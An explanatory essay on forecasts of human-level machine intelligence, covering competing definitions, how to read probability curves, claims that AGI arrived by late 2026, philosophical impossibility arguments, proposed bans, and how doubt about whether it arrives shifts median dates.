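# How seriously to take forecasts of human-level machine intelligence

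## What does a forecast of human-level machine intelligence predict?

Human-level machine intelligence is a general term for artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across the range of intellectual work, rather than beating them at a single task such as chess or arithmetic. The goal is as old as the field. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the founding workshop on AI, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence if it were described precisely enough. People have tried to predict when machines will reach human level ever since. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled sixty-seven computer scientists on the question in the early 1970s. Later researchers ran larger surveys, forecasting websites pooled their users' guesses, and modellers extrapolated trends in computing power.

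A timeline forecast gives the probability that a certain level of AI will exist by each of several dates. Most of the difficulty is in defining that level.

### Four definitions

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided the phrase "human-level", which they found elusive and likely to put respondents off. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a looser name for human-level AI that was then associated with one camp of researchers. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert still replied that it was unclear what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most" was ambiguous too, since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions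 that most working people have.

In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) tried to make such wording more precise. His machine would have to do 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggested that someone worried about jobs might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the skill of the 90th-percentile worker at any price. These definitions describe different events, which could easily happen decades apart.

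The research group AI Impacts kept Müller and Bostrom's term, shortened to HLMI, but set a higher standard for it. According to the group's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, this was partly because it feared respondents had taken the old wording to mean a fairly low level of performance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second question concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to set aside work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

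Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years, even though the two are close to the same thing on paper, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so an HLMI date is conditional on no war or collapse interrupting research.

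A more recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists selected for their accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system still qualifies if running it costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will arrive, so their forecasts are partly predictions about other people's opinions.

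| Definition | Work covered | Standard to reach | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | A typical human | None stated |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Above the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 performance | Five times human cost |

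These definitions have no clear ranking from easy to hard. Any machine that reached HLMI would also meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, so a forecaster who dates HLMI earlier than their milestone has made a mistake. The LEAP definition is harder to rank. A system that was superb at law and accounting but could not wire a house might meet LEAP's definition and fail Müller and Bostrom's. A system that did most jobs about as well as an average worker would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fail LEAP's.

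Some forecasters have a later event in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three events: a capability first existing, probably inside the company that built it; its wide use in products and workplaces; and its measurable effects on the economy or national security. The gaps between them vary widely. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Even specialists can confuse these events. The RAND review describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although survey respondents were told to ignore adoption.

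### Performance and mind

All four definitions concern what a machine can do, and none mentions consciousness. A machine could in principle meet any of them without being conscious. Nearly all published timelines likewise forecast capabilities. Muehlhauser gives practical reasons for this focus. The risks and benefits depend mainly on what machines can do, and capabilities are probably easier to predict than the designs that will produce them.

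People use "AGI" more loosely in everyday speech. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superhuman intelligence or something like having a soul or being conscious. A forecast of "human-level AI by 2047" does not predict when a machine will first be conscious or have a soul.

Another difficulty is that many philosophers take intelligence to be more than good output. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, used an old thought experiment about a look-up table so vast that it holds a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. The table would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers. This seems right as a claim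 about the word, but it doesn't change what the forecasts predict, because a table that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would count as HLMI.

### How to read the curve

A careful forecaster gives, for each date *t*, the probability *F*(*t*) that human-level machine intelligence has been achieved by then, rather than naming a single year. Over time, *F* can rise or stay flat but never fall, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

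Suppose Ada gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. That means she puts a 40% chance on its arriving between 2030 and 2045, 40% between 2045 and 2100, and 10% later or never. Ben gives it 10% by 2040, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2050. Both have a median year of 2045, the year by which they think the odds are even, and a newspaper would report that both "expect AI in 2045". But they disagree about most of what matters for planning. Ada sees a 10% chance by 2030, while Ben sees almost none. By 2050, Ben is nearly sure that human-level AI will exist, while Ada thinks the odds are only a little better than even. Ada also doesn't expect it to arrive in 2045 itself, since she gives that particular year perhaps a 1% or 2% chance.

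A published median year also depends on how the researchers combined respondents' answers. Müller and Bostrom took each respondent's 50% year and reported the median. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year at which the average crossed 50%. The two methods can give different years for the same answers.

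Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred separate events and about seventy happen, that person is well calibrated at that level. If only forty happen, the person is overconfident. A single event doesn't allow this check. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and either outcome would be consistent with a sound forecast, because events given a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten. One event can prove a forecast wrong only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%.

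A single outcome still provides some evidence about who forecast better. If one forecaster gave an event a 2% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened, the outcome would favor the second forecaster by thirty to one, though it would not show that 60% was the right number. But Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to test anyone's calibration on, and that a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to an event without precedent.

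### What AI could do by December 2026

By late 2026 the best AI systems were far better than most people at many kinds of difficult intellectual work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists its scores, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model generated the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify it.

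The systems could also work alone for longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with far longer tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

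Models did less well on work that calls for judgment. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benchmarks may also overstate what the systems can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on research work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. This is one commentator's reconstruction and the exact ratios may be off, but an overestimate is consistent with METR's finding that models do best where a computer can check the answer.

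### Has it already happened?

Several prominent people think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

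A more careful case had appeared in *Nature* that February, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from an informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and reject requirements that people would also fail. Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists these as perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking, and superhuman abilities. Chen and colleagues argue that the evidence has to come from behavior, because nobody looks inside other people's heads to establish that they are intelligent. They sort that evidence into levels. The first is adequate conversation, and judges in a 2025 Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level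 problem solving. The top level is revolutionary discovery, which few humans reach either. They conclude that language models have passed the first two levels, so if individual humans have general intelligence, the models do too.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this changes the meaning of the term. AGI used to mean robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and high scores on known tests are weak evidence of that because developers train for the tests. They cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still answered confidently. They also played down AI's mathematical results as isolated and possibly obscure problems. That description is now out of date, but their objection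 to the definition doesn't depend on it and still holds.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, raises a different objection. Engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting text, and he thinks this explains the models' behavior without any appeal to intelligence. Like Maudlin's look-up table, the objection concerns what intelligence is, so it gives no reason to expect HLMI sooner or later.

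*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities and concludes that AI has reached it in one sense but not in another. The definitions allow more exact answers. On Chen and colleagues' informal standard, human-level AI existed by early 2026. HLMI did not, at least among public models, because it covers *every* task and METR's researchers had found one that they could do and the models could not. LEAP's question allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so a single failure does not settle it. A vote of the panel will decide the answer. When LEAP polled its experts in the spring of 2026, their median forecast for a yes, assuming one comes before 2100, was 2050.

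## Could human-level machine intelligence never arrive?

A careful forecast allows some chance that human-level machine intelligence will never arrive. It might be impossible in principle, or possible but too difficult for anyone to achieve. Or people might be able to build it but never do so, because of a ban, a catastrophe or a loss of interest.

Philosophers made most of the famous impossibility arguments long before modern AI existed. Some concern what machines can do, and others only whether machines understand or experience anything. The second kind doesn't count against HLMI or most other forecast milestones, which require only performance.

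### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy. He noted that people use context to understand ambiguous sentences and recognize objects through processes they aren't aware of. The computer programs of the time followed explicit instructions, and Dreyfus thought no set of instructions could reproduce what people do. He concluded that digital computers might be close to their limit and that researchers would eventually have to turn to non-digital machines.

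Much of Dreyfus's argument held up. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, credit him with foreseeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that decent chess programs were a long way off, and that ambiguity and context would be serious obstacles. Computer scientists had good reason to ignore him, since he had no background in AI, but they would have done better to listen.

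Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers fared worse. The best reply is that programmers don't have to write a rule for everything a computer does. They can train a neural network to recognize cats, for example, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Every step is still digital, yet such programs now recognize objects and cope with ambiguous sentences. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, digital machines could already beat every human at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus's argument was about what computers can do, so it would bear on timelines if it worked, but it only counts against programming them with explicit rules. He later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues think his 1965 paper strongly suggests that he had.

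### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, another philosopher, accepted for the sake of argument that machines could do everything Dreyfus said they couldn't. In a 1980 paper he imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with the program written out as instructions he can read. He follows them by hand and sends out the right Chinese characters. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he doesn't understand Chinese, and nobody else is in the room. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

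Critics reply that Searle plays only the part of the processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese, any more than they expect a single brain cell to. If anything understands, it is the whole system of man, instructions and notes. Searle answered that he could memorize the instructions, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. That may be true, but it is hard to trust our intuitions about a man who has memorized a program far larger than any library. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the thought experiment an "intuition pump".

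Timeline forecasts do not depend on whether Searle was right that a machine with all the behavior of a human being would lack understanding, because his argument sets no limit on what machines can do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts him among the strong skeptics, for whom intelligence may be something only biology can produce. On that view "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name, but changing the name would not change when a machine might do every job better and more cheaply than people.

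Armstrong and colleagues drew one testable prediction from Searle's intuitions, though Searle never made it. If brains have something that programs lack, a team building AI out of brain-like parts should have an advantage over a team writing ordinary software. In 2014, they thought it was too early to judge. The leading systems of 2026 all run on conventional chips, which counts against the prediction.

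### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A computer that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so it is equivalent to a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving other statements from them.
2. For any formal system that includes arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and so G is true.
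3. A human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. For every machine, then, there is a truth that people can see and the machine cannot prove, so no machine is equal to the human mind.

The third step is flawed. The mathematician has shown only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could establish that for a program as complicated as a language model, let alone a human brain.

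Armstrong and colleagues point out that Lucas's argument assumes a real computer program is a perfect reasoner that instantly proves everything that follows from its axioms. Real programs guess and make mistakes, as people do. People may also be subject to Gödel's result. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness results to language models, concedes that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it can be modeled as a finite formal system.

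Taken at face value, Lucas's conclusion limits a machine's performance only very slightly, because it concerns one peculiar sentence that the machine cannot prove, and no job depends on proving it. If incompleteness were a practical obstacle, it should have shown up in mathematics, where the models of late 2026 are strongest.

Another mathematical argument, from Bruce Edmonds, is similarly limited. He used the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, that wouldn't rule out a program that beats people in every situation a person will ever meet.

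### The brain as proof of possibility

The main reason to think human-level machine intelligence is possible is that one kind of physical object, the human brain, already has human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject this argument but set out a formal version of it:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
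3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes. The physicist David Deutsch proposed this principle in 1985, and the computer he had in mind was a quantum computer.

A computer could in principle simulate a brain, and the simulation could do whatever intellectual work the brain can do. In practice, researchers would attempt this through whole brain emulation, scanning a brain and reproducing its workings in software at whatever level of detail matters. Emulation could lead to human-level AI even if every other approach failed, because researchers could copy a brain without knowing what makes it intelligent.

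Landgrebe and Smith have argued since 2022 that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. As materialists, they accept that the mind is physical, but they dispute the rest of the argument. They note that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that physics offers only partial models of nature. Even if the principle is true, they argue, a simulation would have to start from the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody could measure. A perfect simulation would still follow only one of the many paths a brain might take.

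Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody has proved the principle. But an emulation shouldn't need to reproduce every particle. People keep their abilities while their brains warm and cool slightly, lose cells and replace their molecules, so those abilities can't depend on the exact state of each particle. They observe that drugs can impair thinking, which suggests that an emulation would have to reproduce some of the brain's chemistry. It would only have to be as capable as the original person, not predict what that person would do next, just as one twin can be as good an accountant as the other without making the same decisions.

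Landgrebe and Smith's own case for impossibility is about performance. They claim that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can adequately model complex systems such as brains and societies because their behavior is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens over time in a single history can differ from the average across all possible histories. In an example they borrow from the physicist Ole Peters, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a program trained on past data is not guaranteed to work in a world that keeps changing.

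A machine could still succeed without a guarantee. People don't have one either, since they also learn from a single past. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond well to new situations without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But if a physical brain can do that without a mathematical model of the world, it is unclear why a machine would need one. Programmers built software that beat the world's best chess players without modeling a grandmaster's brain.

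Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against this. Their warning that test questions leak into training data and inflate scores is better supported. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. But some of those flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions, which would understate models' abilities. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't show that a capability is missing.

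Human-level AI is possible in principle if people's intellectual work comes from physical processes and a computer can reproduce those processes closely enough to preserve the abilities. These two premises assume less than Deutsch's principle does. Penrose rejects the second because he thinks the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate, but there is little evidence for this.

For human-level machine intelligence to arrive, people must also find a method that works, whether by copying the brain or by some form of learning, and build hardware that can run it. The machines must be cheaper than human workers. None of these conditions involves consciousness.

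### Possible but out of reach

"Possible in principle" can be a weak claim. The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too, a line that appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper accepts that thinking may be a form of computation but argues that nobody can feasibly build a humanlike mind by training a program on data.

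They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behavior and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program, below some maximum length, that picks a behavior a person might show slightly more often than random choice would. Formally, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviors and *B*ₛ the set that people might show in situation *s*. The program *A* has to satisfy

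Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin over chance, ε(*n*), may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. The engineer doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof that this is infeasible relies on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara, who showed that a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows extremely fast as the puzzle gets larger. The solver sees example inputs labelled yes or no, and must work out whether a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver knows that one of these is true.

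Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none. This procedure would efficiently solve an intractable puzzle, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient learning method exists. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will differ from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks. Unlike Searle, they deny that such an AI would perform at a human level.

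Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behavior, but the proof runs it on the puzzle's examples, which could come from almost any source, including a cryptographic code designed to be unlearnable. A method might learn very well from human behavior and still be useless on such codes. The same reasoning would imply that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012.

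To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behavior mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn, even for a method well suited to its structure. Guerzhoy considers a possible shortcut, which is that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some of their behavior may be as hard to learn as a secret code. But if the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier, and if they don't, it may become artificial, like predicting an encrypted message without the key. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has proved that a machine can feasibly learn human behavior, either.

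Evidence since then suggests that machines can learn much of it. Almost no random string of letters is a reply a person might give, yet judges in the 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than not. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that the resemblance disappears under stricter testing. Even so, HLMI doesn't have to be humanlike, just as a chess program can win with moves no person would consider.

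A more common doubt is whether today's methods can produce human-level machine intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds were in academia, and about a fifth were students. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fewer than 475 people may have answered that question, because respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body.

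The 76% comes from a question about one route to AGI, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that AGI is far off or will never come. The same report's chapter on AI with a physical body concludes that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond. Most of those who answered the questions on reasoning expected a different design to succeed, since 61.8% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic rather than learned patterns.

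Sarma and colleagues divide the dispute over scaling into two questions: whether more computing power will keep improving AI, and whether those improvements will ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). A shortage of data could hinder further improvement, since developers may run out of good human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. A forecaster could answer no to both questions and still expect AGI by some other method.

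Progress since the survey has weakened the case against current methods. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists several gaps named in the survey report, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory of particular events. Planning has improved a great deal. The best time horizon at a 50% success rate was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR found public models reaching up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Memory seems to depend partly on setup, since Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Continual learning may remain a gap, though, because keeping notes during a task is different from learning permanently from experience.

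It is harder to say whether the 76% were wrong. Developers changed their training methods as well as using more computing power, so a skeptic could argue that scaling alone would have fallen short. But this hardly matters to whether human-level AI will ever arrive, because the machines improved whatever the cause.

### Stopping short

In 2026, politicians and AI companies began to seriously discuss stopping or slowing AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine covered the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

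The companies' proposals are milder. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a general pause but suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

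Of these proposals, only the Sanders bill could plausibly keep human-level AI from arriving. A 90-day wait would delay it by 90 days, or by a few years if developers repeated the wait many times. Limits on how far machines may surpass people would apply only after machines had caught up. Even the Sanders bill would prevent human-level AI permanently only if it led to a lasting worldwide ban. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 13% chance of surviving a century.

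David Friedman argued in Cato Unbound in 2018 that opposition in some countries is unlikely to stop a useful technology, because only one country has to be willing to develop it. His argument may be weaker for AI than for the genetic technologies he also had in mind, because training a leading model takes huge data centers and scarce chips, which are easier to monitor than a small laboratory. But methods and chips tend to get cheaper, so a ban would probably become harder to enforce each decade.

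A catastrophe could permanently prevent human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about the prospects for computers with subjective experience. In the written answers about timing, the most common obstacle by far was a catastrophe happening first. This risk builds up over time, so it should lower the estimated probability of arrival by late dates more than by early ones. But only human extinction or a permanent collapse would rule out HLMI forever, since survivors of a lesser disaster could start again. The HLMI forecasts from AI Impacts exclude most of this risk because they are conditional on science continuing undisturbed.

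Loss of interest seems the least likely reason for progress to stop, given how much money human-level AI could make. More plausibly, companies might never automate the last few tasks because nobody will pay for it. HLMI requires machines to be better than humans at *every* task, so it would then never arrive, even if machines did nearly all the work.

### How likely is "never"?

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed a group that included philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a typical human's. In answer to separate questions, the median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. Only eight of the 66 who answered put the chance of creation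 below 50%.

| Date | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |
| Ever | 73% |

The typical answer therefore implies a 27% chance that digital minds are never created. About 10 points of that come from doubt about whether they are possible. The other 17 come from the chance that they are possible but people never create them, because the task is too hard, regulators or developers decide against it, or a catastrophe prevents it. The split is approximate, since medians from separate questions don't subtract exactly.

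Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important. Researchers who specialize in digital minds gave a median of about 50% for 2040, while the professional forecasters gave 15%, though there were only seven of them.

These figures are for digital minds, so they are only a rough guide to HLMI, and they probably overstate the chance that it never arrives. Searle's argument counts against digital minds because they must have experiences, but HLMI only has to match human performance. Some participants also thought people might choose not to create digital minds because they would owe them moral consideration. That reason is weaker for machines that feel nothing. Most participants expected AGI to arrive before digital minds.

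Informed people's views on whether human-level machine intelligence will ever arrive span the full range of probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine will ever reach AGI, which amounts to a 100% probability that it never arrives. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil treats the merger of human and machine intelligence as humanity's destiny, which implies a probability close to 0%. Chen and colleagues believe that human-level AI already exists by their informal standard, so they would give 0%.

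Others avoid numbers. The legal scholar Ryan Calo said AI that approximates all of human cognition is "somewhere between a century and infinity away". Friedman thought this far too confident and said such AI could arrive next week, next century or never. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that superintelligence is probably feasible and that technological trends will probably continue, but that neither is guaranteed.

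It is hard to defend certainty that human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, or certainty that it never will. The arguments that it is impossible either fail or don't show a limit on how well machines can perform, and nobody can rule out a lasting ban or a catastrophe that prevents it. A probability between a few percent and about 20% that HLMI never arrives seems reasonable. Most of that probability comes from the chance that something stops people before they build it.

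## How does doubt about "whether" change an estimate of "when"?

A forecast often gives dates for human-level machine intelligence on the assumption that it will arrive. To include the chance that it never does, let *p* be the probability that the event ever happens, and let *G*(*t*) be the probability that it has happened by date *t* if it ever happens. The overall probability *F*(*t*) that it has happened by date *t* is

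*F*(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*).

Someone who thinks human-level AI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it ever does, must give it a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050.

As the years pass, the conditional chance *G* climbs toward 100%, so the overall chance *F* levels off at *p*. A forecaster whose *p* is 80% therefore has no date by which arrival is 90% likely. *F* reaches 50% when *G* reaches 50%/*p*, which is 62.5% for this forecaster. If *p* is below 50%, *F* never reaches 50% and there is no median year, but a forecaster whose *p* is above 10% can still say when the chance reaches 10%.

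It is hard to tell from survey answers where a probability curve levels off. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, the researchers' combined estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience will exist was 71% for 2100, 79% for 2150 and 83% for 2200. The curve might level off below 90% or rise slowly to 100% over a thousand years, but the difference hardly matters to anyone making plans today.

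### From 2050 to 2057

Experts on the LEAP panel forecast "whether" and "when" separately. In the panel's eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, by LEAP's demanding standard for non-physical professional work. The experts also estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. Multiplying the chance they gave for each date by 80% gives the overall chance by that date.

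| Date | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the median year moves from 2050 to about 2057. Readers can easily miss that the 2050 median assumes AGI arrives before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the heading above these results includes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is 40%.

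Seven years is a small correction compared with the effect of asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI), which moved the median by 69 years in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The correction stays small only if doubt about "whether" is mild. If the experts had put the probability of arrival at 95% instead of 80%, the same conditional dates would give a median of about 2052. At 60% the median would be about 2077, and at 50% it would be 2100.

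The correction is larger when the probability of arrival rises slowly around the median year. Caviola and Saad's participants gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050, and a 73% chance of ever existing. Assuming that digital minds arrive at some point, the first three chances are 27%, 55% and 68% (each original figure divided by 0.73). The conditional median is then about 2038, twelve years before the overall median of 2050, and a journalist could report either year from the same answers.

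The LEAP calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians from separate questions. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances are 25%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panelists who most doubted AGI also expected it latest. They probably tend to, since someone who thinks the problem is very hard has reason to give both a low *p* and late dates. For the same reason, a skeptic with a personal *p* of 30% should check whether the experts' conditional dates still seem right before combining the two.

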